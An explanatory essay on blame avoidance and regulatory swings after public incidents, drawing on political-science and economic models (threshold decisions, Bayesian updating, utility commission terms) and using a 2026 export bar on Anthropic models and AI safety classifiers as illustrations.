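# Blame avoidance and swings in AI regulation after public incidents

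## What blame avoidance and regulatory oscillation mean

Blame avoidance means choosing an action because it reduces the blame one may receive, even if the public is worse off. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly among politicians and civil servants. It is one explanation for regulatory oscillation, the repeated movement of rules from too strict to too lax and back. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the American AI company Anthropic. Anthropic then shut both off for everyone (Kahn 2026). The government lifted the bar on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

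The dates alone are not enough to tell whether this episode fits such a pattern. Officials may have feared being responsible for the release of a dangerous model, but they may also have learned something in those eighteen days that made the bar unnecessary.

### Two errors, and who can make them

A salient incident is a failure or near-failure that gets wide public attention, however much harm it does. Attention and harm can move in opposite directions. The political scientist Christopher Hood noted in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game* (2002) that after the United States deregulated its airlines, the public blamed politicians for accidents even though accidents were becoming rarer.

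Anyone who decides whether to allow something can make two kinds of error. A permissive error is allowing something that turns out to be harmful. A restrictive error is blocking or delaying something that would have done more good than harm. AI companies face both with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block or reroute requests they rate as dangerous. If a user words a request for attack code so oddly that the classifier lets it through, and then uses the code to break into a hospital's network, the classifier has made a permissive error. Restrictive errors are more mundane. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it trained in June 2026 would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Those requests go to a less capable model instead, so a great many users may each lose a little.

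Both definitions depend on results. An official who approves a product on excellent evidence still commits a permissive error if the product later hurts people, even though the approval was not careless. The distinction between error and carelessness matters because the public often sees the result but never the evidence.

Rules for AI come from legislatures, government agencies and the companies themselves. The European Union's AI Act was passed by a legislature and is general and slow to change. The June bar came from an agency and was not a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a letter requiring one company to get a licence before any export or transfer of the named models. Lab policy teams (the staff who decide what a model may do and when to release it) set limits that no law spells out.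 For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, on a larger scale than in any earlier launch.

A company's strictness can add to the law's. In an August 2026 post on Techdirt's *EU AI Act* page, Mike Masnick criticised the Act's approach to AI-generated text and observed that Anthropic had complied by watermarking its models' output, apparently more broadly than the law requires. A user who encounters the watermarking cannot easily tell how much of the strictness came from the Act and how much from the company.

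### Why officeholders fear blame more than they want credit

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit, which an older view had emphasized. Weaver attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. A similar idea appears in prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk.

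Suppose a reform gives a million people £100 each and takes £100 from each of another million. If voters weighed gains and losses equally, the minister responsible would neither gain nor lose support. If they weigh losses twice as heavily, the minister loses support, and to prevent that the reform would have to give out £200 for every £100 it took. A minister who understands this will pass up some reforms that would do good overall.

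Weaver derived a set of tactics from this. Politicians keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass difficult decisions to somebody else, or back a side once it is clear that it will win. They also give up discretion, even where using it would have brought them credit, because it is hard to blame someone who had no choice. Even well-intentioned politicians have reason to use these tactics, since they must stay in office to act on their intentions. Weaver warned that those who fail to avoid blame "are likely to find themselves unemployed".

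There is reason to doubt the well-known premise that voters punish losses. If they do, governments that cut welfare benefits should suffer for it at elections, but Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, reports that there seems to be no systematic punishment of this kind. A defender of Weaver could reply that these governments may have escaped punishment because they were good at avoiding blame. A defender could also reply that the theory requires only that politicians expect punishment. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, hold that the perceived threat, not necessarily the actual one, triggers blame avoidance. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because expectations are difficult to observe from outside.

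Other parts of the literature remain unsettled. Twight's *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* (1991) tried to explain both motives in one account and applied it to US asbestos policy from the 1920s through the 1980s. *On credit and blame* (2017) argued that scholars still used both terms constantly without agreeing on what they meant, and urged more study of blame from the public's side. Most of this work also concerns public officeholders. Staff at an AI company answer to executives, customers, courts and regulators instead of voters, so applying Weaver's theory to them is a plausible extension that needs its own evidence.

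### Three ways to avoid blame

Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) sorts the tactics into three strategies. In presentational strategies, officeholders try to win the argument, change the subject, close the matter, or keep a low profile until it passes. Times Higher Education's review of the book cited Britain's coalition government, whose two parties both blamed their Labour predecessor for the state of the economy. Agency strategies move responsibility to others. For example, officials who must decide on early parole for potentially dangerous prisoners often rely on a commission of experts to back them up. In policy strategies, officeholders choose the option that will attract the least blame. Legislators who tie benefits to inflation by formula, for example, never have to vote on an unpopular figure.

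Handing responsibility to others protects politicians from blame less than one might expect. During Britain's railway crisis of 2000, 42% of respondents in one poll held the previous Conservative government "greatly to blame", years after it had privatised the network. Handing a question to experts also creates a dilemma, which Hood saw in the British response to BSE, a fatal cattle disease. If ministers choose all their experts from one school of thought, the panel will probably agree, which helps protect the ministers from blame. But the narrower the panel, the more likely outside experts are to dispute its findings, and then the ministers share the blame.

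Policy strategies matter most for regulation, because this is where the wish to escape blame can change how strict a rule is. The strictest rule is not always the safest one for the official. For example, after Conservative ministers were blamed for rash assurances during the BSE crisis that beef was safe, the newly elected Labour government banned the sale of beef on the bone to avoid the same fate. But it had misjudged where the blame would fall. Public opinion turned sharply against the ban as soon as it came in, and people who defied it became "martyrs", which made enforcement politically awkward.

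Much blame avoidance happens before anything has gone wrong. Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance using two probabilities. The first, *p*, is the chance that an event grows into a public controversy. The second, *q*, is the chance that the officeholder then loses a job, a promotion or a reputation over it. The officeholder's risk is *p* × *q*. Anticipatory moves mainly lower *p*, for instance by applying a controversial policy more strictly in a way that pleases constituents, or by settling a thorny issue behind closed doors. Some, such as delegation, can also prepare officials for a later controversy. Reactive moves, such as a public defence during a scandal, lower *q*. An official who has hidden or delegated a decision cannot easily claim credit if it turns out well. Studies of regulation that count reactions to incidents will miss the caution that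 officials adopted in advance.

Officials may also misjudge their own interest once a crisis has begun. In experiments with invented and real-world crises, Miller and Reeves found in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* that the public thought better of a leader who accepted responsibility than of one who deflected it. This evidence concerns leaders' public image and may not apply to a mid-level regulator, who can lose a post without the public ever forming an opinion.

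Hood sees benefits as well as drawbacks in blame. Blame can help establish who is responsible, because somebody has to answer when people keep asking who made a decision. It can also push officials towards the right decision. If the public blames regulators in proportion to the harm they could have prevented, a regulator who cares only about avoiding blame will behave much like one who cares about preventing harm. Problems arise when blame is out of proportion to preventable harm, so proving that an official was avoiding blame does not prove that the resulting rule was bad.

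### What can follow an incident

People often assume that crises produce regulation. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, quote an earlier judgement that this belief is so common as to be "virtually unexamined", and they give exceptions in both directions. Mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps brought no significant change in the rules, while no crisis preceded the Acid Rain Program of 1990. Their case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes can't show how often crises change the rules, because they wanted to study how that change happens and mostly chose cases where it did.

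Four patterns are possible after a salient incident.

| Pattern | Soon after the incident | Years later | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Decisions stay as they were | Still the same | Similar products get the same treatment before and after, whatever officials announced |
| Lasting correction | Rules tighten | Rules stay tighter | Current evidence of risk still supports the stricter rule |
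| Ratchet | Rules tighten | Rules loosen in part, or not at all | Some of the tightening outlives the reason for it |
| Oscillation | Rules tighten too far | Rules loosen too far, then tighten again after another incident | Several swings, each larger than the change in the risk |

The first row is easy to misjudge because the responses described in *Policy Shock*, which ends with the chapter by Balleisen and colleagues, range from "cosmetically masking inaction" to stricter standards. A new office that approves exactly what the old one did is not a change, so an observer has to look at decisions as well as the text of the rules.

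A lasting correction and a ratchet can look identical on a chart, because in both cases regulation tightens and does not fully loosen afterwards. Only separate evidence about the risk can distinguish them. The idea of a ratchet comes from work on the size of government. Coyne, Hall and Owens (2025), in *Ratchet effect*, describe a government that grows in a crisis and then shrinks, but not to its original size. Hanke and Higgs (2001), in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet*, mainly emphasise emergencies such as wars and depressions, when governments pass laws and create bureaux that often become permanent.

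The economist Tyler Cowen objected that most of the growth in government would probably have happened anyway (quoted in Econlib 2014). Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet it still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski 2001) found that in rich OECD countries from 1975 to 1998, spending as a share of national income rose in recessions and fell back only partly in expansions. It put the long-run effect at about 2% of GDP, which explains only part of the growth in spending. Cowen's point also applies to the strictness of regulation. To call a tightened rule a ratchet, one needs some idea of where the rule was heading without the incident, perhaps from a similar country or industry that did not have one.

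Oscillation takes the longest record to establish. One tightening followed by one loosening is a single swing, and although economists have formal models of such swings, observers still need to watch for a second. This is difficult for AI because the rules are new and counts of harm are patchy. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Without such a system, observers can see that a rule has changed but have little idea whether the risk has changed too.

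A later loosening does not show that the earlier tightening was an overshoot, meaning a change larger than the new evidence justified. Suppose an agency blocks any AI model that it thinks has more than a 2% chance of causing serious harm within a year. It estimates the risk from one model at 1% and allows it. Then someone reports a way around the model's safeguards, the agency raises its estimate to 5%, and it blocks the model. Two weeks of testing bring the estimate back to 1%, and the agency lifts the block. The agency applied the same 2% threshold throughout, and each decision was right given the evidence at the time, even though the sequence looks like panic and retreat from outside.

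The risk may also have fallen in the meantime. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted its bar in June 2026 after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including reporting malicious activity to the government. The department kept the right to reimpose the bar. Or the loosening may be a mistake. When a strict rule prevents incidents, it starts to look unnecessary, and officials drop it while it is still working.

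Showing an overshoot therefore requires asking what decision-makers knew when they tightened the rules, what they could have found out in the time they had, and whether a milder measure would have dealt with the same risk.

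## How fear of blame shifts a yes-or-no decision

An official can weigh all the available evidence and still set too strict a rule if a permissive error would bring the official more trouble than a restrictive one. This is often the case, because the public usually hears about permissive errors and rarely about restrictive ones.

### Why only some victims have names

When a regulator approves a product that turns out to poison people, doctors record the cases, reporters interview the families, and anyone can look up who approved it and when. If the regulator blocks a product that would have been safe, nobody uses it, so nobody finds out that it was safe. Some people stay ill or pay more for something worse, but they have no way of connecting this to the regulator's decision. A statistician might estimate how many people were affected but could not identify them.

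Regulators also struggle to tell when they have wrongly blocked a product. Allowing a product produces evidence about whether that was a mistake, but blocking it cuts off that evidence. Officials who block too much can go for years without seeing a case they would recognise as an error.

This is only a tendency, because the company behind a blocked product knows what it lost and has lawyers to argue its case, and patients with a fatal disease may know the name of the drug they are waiting for. Software also differs from medicine, because a programmer sees immediately when a safety classifier refuses a harmless request and can complain the same day.

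### Where to draw the line

Suppose a regulator scores every product for apparent risk and blocks those that score above a threshold, *t*. A safety classifier does much the same with requests. The scores of safe products follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). The scores of harmful products follow the same curve shifted to the right by *d*, written N(*d*,1). The shift *d* measures how well the score separates the two groups. When *d* is 0 the score is useless, and when *d* is 4 the curves hardly overlap.

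A share *p* of all products is harmful. Letting a harmful product through causes a loss of *H*, blocking a safe one causes a loss of *R*, and correct decisions cause no loss. The best threshold minimizes the expected loss.

The first is to look at products that score exactly *t*. If allowing them did more harm on average than blocking them, the regulator should lower the threshold, and in the opposite case raise it. At the best threshold the two must balance:

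*p* · *H* · φ(*t* − *d*) = (1 − *p*) · *R* · φ(*t*)

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, which is proportional to e^(−*x*²/2).

The second step is to solve for *t*. Dividing one curve by the other, φ(*t* − *d*)/φ(*t*), leaves e^(*dt* − *d*²/2), because the *t*² terms cancel. This must equal (1 − *p*)*R*/(*pH*). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*t* = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) · ln[(1 − *p*)*R* / (*pH*)]

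The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The logarithm lowers the threshold, which makes the rule stricter, when harmful products are common or very damaging, and raises it when safe products are common and valuable. Statisticians can use the same reasoning to decide how strong a drug trial's result must be before the drug is approved.

Fear of blame acts as a weight on one of the costs, *H*. A regulator who expects a scandal over every harmful product may act as if *H* were three times its real size, which is a blame weight of 3. After years without an incident, the same regulator may act as if *H* were a third of its real size. The table uses the invented values *d* = 2, *p* = 0.05, *R* = 1 and *H* = 20. Every row gives the loss at the true costs, whatever the blame weight.

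| How the regulator counts a permissive error | Threshold | Safe products blocked | Harmful products allowed | Expected loss per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times its true cost | 0.43 | 34% | 6% | 0.376 |
| At its true cost | 0.97 | 16.5% | 15% | 0.309 |
| A third of its true cost | 1.52 | 6% | 32% | 0.378 |

Both distortions raise the loss by about 22%, but they would look very different from outside. Out of 1,000 products, 50 are harmful. At the best threshold, the regulator lets about 8 of them through and blocks 157 safe ones. With a blame weight of 3, it lets only 3 harmful products through but blocks 319 safe ones. Blocking the five extra harmful products prevents about 95 units of harm, while blocking the extra safe ones causes about 162. The public sees the drop from eight to three and reasonably concludes that the tightening worked. Anyone who counts only the visible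 errors, the harmful products that get through, will always prefer a stricter rule until the regulator blocks everything.

Better tests reduce the harm from blame. Tripling the blame weight lowers the threshold by ln(3)/*d*, so as *d* grows, the threshold shifts less and fewer products score near it. With *d* = 3, the extra loss falls from 0.067 to about 0.025 per product. With *d* = 1, the regulator blocks 74% of safe products, compared with 33% at the best threshold. Tests for new technologies are probably usually cruder than tests for old ones, so blame should distort decisions about new technologies more.

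The model also explains why it is hard to prove that fear of blame shifted a decision. A threshold of 0.43 would be right if *H* really were 60, or if an incident had convinced the regulator that about 14% of products were harmful rather than 5%. Telling fear from learning requires comparing regulators who face similar risks but have different reasons to worry about criticism.

### Firms complain too

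So far the criticism has come from the public and has concerned harmful products. Regulated firms also complain, but about strictness, and their complaints add weight to *R* in the formula. Only the ratio of the two weights affects *t*, so a regulator who counts restrictive errors at three times their weight picks the same lax threshold, 1.52, as one who counts permissive errors at a third of their weight. A regulator who feared both kinds of criticism equally would set the right threshold.

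Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, studied a case where the firms' complaints probably mattered most. US state utility commissions control what electricity companies may charge. If a company's costs have fallen, the commission should open a rate review and cut prices. If they have not, a review wastes time. The company knows its costs, but the commission has only an imperfect estimate.

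In Leaver's model, commissioners want to decide well, but they also want future employers and professional colleagues to think them competent. The company can exploit this by publicising the commission's mistakes when it has been tough and keeping quiet when it has been generous. An able commissioner has little to fear from this, because the facts will usually support a tough decision. A less able one has a reason to leave prices alone, because without a review there is no decision for anyone to examine. But if less able commissioners always did this, toughness alone would prove ability, and they would want to be tough too. In equilibrium, they sometimes follow their evidence and sometimes are generous regardless of it.

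Whether fear of blame makes a regulator strict or lax depends on which error outsiders can see and who has a reason to point it out. In price regulation, the visible error is being too strict, because a court review reveals the company's cost data, while households never learn that they overpay by a few dollars a month when the regulator is too lax.

Another explanation for lax regulators is capture, the theory that agencies come to serve the industry they regulate because it rewards them. Leaver found that the two theories imply opposite effects of longer terms for commissioners. Commissioners on short terms must soon look for other work, so they should worry more about their reputations, and longer terms should make them bolder. But if firms buy favours, longer terms should make regulators softer, because the two sides have time to build the trust such deals need.

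The test used 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with an average rise of 6.3 percentage points in the yearly chance that a utility faced a rate review. The rise was 12.4 points where operating costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most, as one would expect if timid commissioners had been passing up justified price cuts. The raw figures also link shorter terms to fewer reviews. In five states that changed their terms, on average to shorter ones, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In states that kept long terms, it fell from 57% to 25%. The difference between the two drops is large but imprecise, and significant only at the 10% level.

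Each extra year of term length was also associated with prices about 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver estimated this at roughly $20 a year for an average household, but based that figure on a household using 105 million BTU of electricity, or nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours, about three times what a typical American home uses. The real saving was probably closer to $7 a year.

Another difficulty is that the yearbooks behind the data often did not record whether the commission or the company had asked for a review. But if companies seeking price rises had driven the result, longer terms should have gone with higher bills, and they did not. Commissioners who serve longer may also get better at the job, and Leaver could not follow individuals to check. However, in eleven states that had cut their terms since the mid-1970s, Leaver found that reviews dropped by about 20 points straight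 after the cut and did not drift down over the following years. This pattern fits a loss of job security, which is immediate, better than a loss of experience, which is gradual.

These results are strong evidence against the version of capture in which firms bribe regulators and long terms make bribery easier. They are weaker evidence against another version, in which regulators please an industry because they hope to work in it, since a commissioner hoping for such a job would also be softest when the term was short. Leaver thought this second version unlikely because legislation had largely closed the "revolving door" between commissions and utilities. *Oust the Louse*, a study of why utility commissioners leave office, offers limited evidence that the revolving door is not the main reason they leave. Leaver also accepted that both motives might be present, with firms finding criticism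 more effective than bribery.

### Ways of avoiding the decision

Officials who fear blame can do more than move a threshold. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) compared how Britain managed six risks: radon in homes, dangerous dogs, road accidents, benzene in the air, pesticide residues in food and water, and the release of convicted paedophiles. Only benzene, pesticides and released offenders had come under growing pressure for openness over the previous two decades. Hood and Rothstein interviewed officials and others involved, and traced how the organisations responded.

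The case of released offenders comes closest to the threshold model. The Sex Offenders Act 1997 required the police to record the names and addresses of child sex offenders. If a registered offender attacked another child, people could now ask why the police had known where he lived and done nothing. Police and probation officers protected themselves by erring on the side of caution and classing a large number of offenders as "high risk". As with products, a new offence had a victim and could be traced to a named official, whereas wrongly classing a man as high risk made no headlines. Much of the burden fell on local authorities and housing organisations, and a few councils refused to house such offenders at all. The government then created secure accommodation inside a prison for the hardest cases, despite strong local objections.

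With pesticides in drinking water, the same wish to avoid trouble first made officials lax. A European directive of 1980 set a limit that was practically zero. According to people Hood and Rothstein interviewed, British officials at first assumed that the water met it, which spared them from testing much. When research showed that it often did not, ministers told suppliers they could ignore the limit if they met looser ones based on health. The state owned the suppliers then, so ministers would have faced both the blame and the bill. After privatisation in 1989, companies had to publish their results, and they spent about £2 billion to meet the European limit. They could pass the whole cost on to customers, who had no other supplier. If the government's scientists were right that most of the breaches posed no danger to health, customers gained little from this spending.

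For benzene, officials chose a third option. In 1997 the government set an air quality target that would take effect only in 2004, by which time it expected cleaner engines and fuels to have achieved most of the reduction. It also made local councils responsible for assessing air quality, so that it would be unclear whom to blame if the air did not improve. Anyone judging strictness by the text of the rules would have recorded this as a tightening.

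Officials also wrote checklists. A probation officer who had followed the written procedure had a defence if someone they supervised reoffended, and several interviewees said this was part of the checklists' purpose. This defence can make officials less afraid of permissive errors, and so less inclined to be too strict, but it also gives them a reason to care more about the form than about the offender.

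Three cases are too few to show how common these responses are, and Hood and Rothstein studied openness, not strictness. They also noticed that defensive behaviour sometimes helped. Police, probation officers and housing officials began to share information partly to share the blame, and so each knew more about the offenders they supervised.

### How often officials protect themselves

Surveys give a rough idea of how common this behaviour is. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration about their ten most important decisions of the past year, and in how many they had passed over the option they thought best for the organisation in favour of one that protected themselves. The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one such decision, and 17% reported five or more.

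These figures are probably too low, because people under-report things they are not proud of. The sample may also be unrepresentative. The administration had about 20,000 managers, and the invitation passed from superior to subordinate, so a superior who feared the results could have declined to forward it.

The survey had no question about whether defensive decisions had been too strict or too lax, but the managers' examples suggest that there were some of each. One manager had kept a senior colleague in the team, knowing that this would do damage, because moving him would have meant a fight. Sixteen months later parts of the team's work were still at a standstill. Avoiding conflict was the most common theme, in 35% of the examples, followed by giving in to pressure from above, in 19%.

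Artinger and colleagues found that managers reported more defensive decisions when their teams responded to failure by looking first for a culprit. The correlation is moderate, at about 0.3, and the influence could run partly in the other direction if managers who protect themselves describe their teams as harsh to justify it. Voters and politicians mattered less than the theory of blame avoidance might suggest. After the researchers allowed for other differences, managers who said that elected politicians directly influenced their work reported no more defensive decisions than the rest.

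Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Coping with uncertainty*, an experiment that gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive decisions when psychological safety was low, meaning that people did not feel safe admitting mistakes, and leaders did not seem authentic. An authentic leader could make up for a lack of safety. The researchers also estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue, though they call this a first estimate.

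Wanting to serve the public may not do much to prevent defensive decisions. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022) reports a survey of 144 German public financial managers that found no significant direct link between the two. With so few respondents, the survey could have missed a modest link. Still, the result fits Leaver's model, in which commissioners make bad decisions even though they care about the public.

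### Judging the reasoning or the result

If blame for bad results distorts decisions, an obvious remedy is to judge officials on how they reached a decision (process accountability) rather than how it turned out (outcome accountability). A regulator who approved a harmful product on excellent evidence would then have no reason to fear blame. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea for decades. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of work published from 1970 to 2016, covers 266 experiments on accountability in general, most of which developed separately from research on public administration.

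*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that compare judging people on how they decide with judging them on the results. In most of the experiments, judging the process worked better. People who expected to explain their reasoning were less likely to keep spending on failing projects and gave more realistic probabilities. One explanation is that they worried a little less because a defensible procedure would protect them from blame.

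Patil and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to real organisations. Laboratory participants usually did not know what the experimenter considered good reasoning, so they had to think hard about how to defend their choices to anyone. Agency staff generally know which procedure their superiors approve of and can follow it without much thought. The checklists in the British offender system are an example of what can result.

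The benefit of process accountability is inconsistent even in the laboratory. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that it improved judgement in simple tasks, but not in complex ones where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, found no benefit.

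The longest test had the opposite result. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people to be held accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, or both equally. Over ten months, they forecast the answers to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The averaged forecasts scored 0.28 for people judged on accuracy, 0.30 for those judged on both, and 0.33 for those judged on reasoning. However, people judged on reasoning wrote explanations that helped other forecasters more.

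Chang and colleagues could test only one version of process accountability. Half of the process score came from other people's ratings and half from habits such as updating forecasts often and adding links, so a better measure of good reasoning might have done better. A more important limit for regulation is that every question in the tournament eventually had an answer, so forecasters lost points both for giving a 90% chance to a missile test that never happened and for giving 10% to one that did. A regulator who blocks a safe product gets no such correction. If regulators were judged by known results, only their permissive errors would count against them, and their safest course would be to block nearly everything.

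Outcome accountability could still work where someone measures both kinds of error. An AI company can do this more easily than a drug agency, because it can review a sample of the requests its classifier refused and count how many were harmless.

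## Why rules tighten after an incident and loosen in quiet years

If an official's fear of blame never changed, their rules would be too strict or too lax by about the same amount every year, so something must change for rules to swing. That could be publicity, which rises after an incident and then fades. But rules can also swing when no official fears blame, because regulators learn from rare events, public demand for protection rises and falls, and corrections take effect late.

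### Learning from a short record

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate how many serious accidents a technology causes each year. If accidents happen independently at a steady average rate, λ, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The regulator can describe its rough idea of λ with a Gamma distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible rate is. The curve has two settings, *a* and *b*, which work like a record of *a* accidents in *b* years, and its average is *a*/*b*.

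If *n* accidents then happen over *t* years, the regulator multiplies the plausibility of each rate by the chance that it would have produced those accidents. Leaving out constants, this gives

λ^(*a*−1) · e^(−*b*λ) × λ^*n* · e^(−*t*λ) = λ^(*a*+*n*−1) · e^(−(*b*+*t*)λ)

The result is another Gamma curve, with an average of (*a* + *n*)/(*b* + *t*). The regulator adds the new accidents to the old ones and the new years to the old ones, then divides total accidents by total years.

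| Starting record | Estimated accidents per year | After one accident in the next year | After five years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accident in 10 years | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.067 |
| 10 accidents in 100 years | 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.095 |

Both regulators initially expect one accident every ten years. A single accident nearly doubles the estimate of the regulator with the short record, and five quiet years cut it by a third. The estimate of the regulator with the long record barely changes in either case. In the threshold model, if the assumed share of harmful products moves in step with these estimates, the regulator with the short record blocks 26% of safe products after the accident and 12% after the quiet years. The regulator with the long record blocks about 18% and 16%.

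A poorly informed regulator therefore swings even without any fear of blame, and none of these swings is an overshoot.

A regulator that counts accidents also tightens suddenly and relaxes slowly. After the accident, both regulators need nine quiet years before their estimates return to 0.10 (2/20 and 11/110).

If the true risk is stable, a regulator who only counts accidents should adjust the rules less and less as the record grows. A regulator with a century of data who still doubles the strictness of a rule after one accident must have some other reason. It could be a good one, since investigators may find that the accident came from a fault shared by hundreds of other products. Old records also become less useful when the technology changes. Accidents with the AI models of two years ago may be a poor guide to the risks of today's models, so an AI regulator could have only a short useful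 record for a long time.

### When the public stops asking for protection

Regulators also need political support, which can fade even if the public reasons sensibly. *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under- and Over-Regulation* (Aizenman, 2009) models a country that has just liberalised its financial system and now risks a crisis in each period. Regulation costs everyone the same amount and lowers the chance of a crisis, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. A crisis would certainly hit some people, while the rest would each have some chance of escaping it. The majority decides how much to spend on regulation.

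In Aizenman's numerical example, a crisis costs each person it hits a quarter of a normal income. It is certain to hit 30% of the population, and each of the other 70% has a 50% chance of being hit. The 70% win the vote, and they weigh the cost of regulation against their own risk rather than the population's average risk of 65%, so they choose too little regulation from the start.

| Believed chance of a crisis without regulation | Majority's spending on regulation, as a share of income | Best spending for the average person |
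|---|---|---|
| 67% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 0 | 1.5% |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

The table applies the model's equations to the shares that Aizenman states. Aizenman's own figures for the average person are higher, at 4.15% when people put the chance of a crisis at 50% and 2% when they put it at 25%, but they fit the equations only if the two groups' shares are swapped. The main result still holds after the correction, but over a narrower range. When people put the chance of a crisis between about 26% and 34%, the majority wants no regulation, although some regulation would benefit the average person.

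Belief falls into this range because people update it as calm years go by. Aizenman uses a Beta distribution, the counterpart for yes-or-no events of the Gamma distribution for counts. A belief equivalent to having seen *a* crises and *b* calm periods puts the chance of a crisis at *a*/(*a* + *b*), which falls to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *t*) after *t* more calm periods. If people know very little, so that *a* and *b* are both 1, one calm period lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%, which is enough for the majority to abandon regulation. If *a* and *b* are both 10, the same drop takes ten calm periods. Aizenman concluded that runs of good luck do the most damage after unprecedented reforms, when financial products are new to the public.

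The updating formula treats a calm period as if there had been no regulation, although the 2.6% that the majority spends would cut the chance of a crisis from 50% to about 21%. Calm was therefore likely anyway, so it is weak evidence that the environment is safe. Starting with *a* and *b* at 1, a person who understood this would lower their estimate of the underlying risk only to about 45% and continue to support regulation. A person who credited the calm to a safe environment would lower it to 33% and vote to end regulation. If the underlying risk had been 50%, ending regulation would raise the chance of a crisis from about 21% back to 50%.

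Aizenman assumes that the public sees only a blurred signal of how hard the regulator is working. In an example where effort is either high or low, a regulator who works hard gets credit, on average, for half of the extra effort. The public therefore attributes too much of the calm to a safe environment and supports less regulation in future. Aizenman's *On Prudent Regulation* (2009), a version for general readers, draws a comparison with traditional Chinese medicine, in which patients customarily pay the doctor while they are well and stop when they fall ill. Financial regulators face the opposite arrangement, because a healthy economy makes them look unnecessary.

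Overregulation has a smaller place in this theory. In the table, the majority spends less than the best amount even after a crisis has raised the believed risk to 67%. The formal model can produce too much regulation only if the people who are certain to be hit are in the majority. Aizenman argued in words, rather than in the model, that a crisis that costs far more than expected may push rules past the right level. Few people will object, because the entrepreneurs who lose out, like the would-be users of a wrongly blocked product, do not know they are the ones losing out.

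Crises do not always lead to tighter rules. Aizenman pointed out that Mexico and Korea opened their financial systems further after their crises in the 1990s. Aizenman thought this was probably because those crises were local and the world economy was growing, so the two countries could recover by exporting more.

### Politicians who exaggerate to look competent

Voters in Aizenman's model choose the rules directly. In reality they elect politicians, who may change the rules more than the voters want. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) models a politician who limits the share of a bank's assets that can go into risky investments. In a recession these investments lose either a little or a lot, and voters do not know which. Bankers would prefer no limit, because other people bear any loss beyond the bank's own capital.

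The best limit for society is the bank's capital divided by the rate of loss, since the capital then just covers the loss. For example, a bank whose capital is 10% of its assets should put at most half of those assets into something that could lose 20% of its value, and at most a quarter into something that could lose 40%.

In the model, competent politicians know which loss to expect, while incompetent ones know no more than the voters. Voters prefer to re-elect competent politicians, but they can see only the limit, not whether it is right. When the public is optimistic, incompetent politicians set the limit at 50%. Competent politicians who know that the risk is low would like to do the same, but then voters could not tell them apart, so they set a looser limit, perhaps 60%. Incompetent politicians do not copy them, because they also care about the country and, as far as they know, the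 loss could be 40%. Voters therefore take the looser limit as a sign of competence. When the public is pessimistic and the risk is high, competent politicians set the limit below 25% for the same reason.

When the public feels strongly and is wrong, competent politicians don't need to exaggerate. A limit of 25% during a boom already sets them apart, because an incompetent politician would think it far too costly. So when public feeling is extreme, politicians overshoot only in the direction the public already leans.

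According to the paper's abstract, a polarised electorate contributes to this effect, but the relationship in the model's equations is less simple. Polarisation here means that voters care more about other issues, such as abortion, than about competence. As it rises, exaggeration falls, because a reputation for competence wins fewer votes. But exaggeration works only if there is some polarisation. If competence decided elections, incompetent politicians would copy any limit, however reckless, and competent ones could not stand out.

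Almasi and colleagues cite similar theories by Kartik and colleagues (2015) and Bils (2020), in which politicians overreact to private information for electoral reasons. Almasi and colleagues add the idea that the same motive can also produce underreaction.

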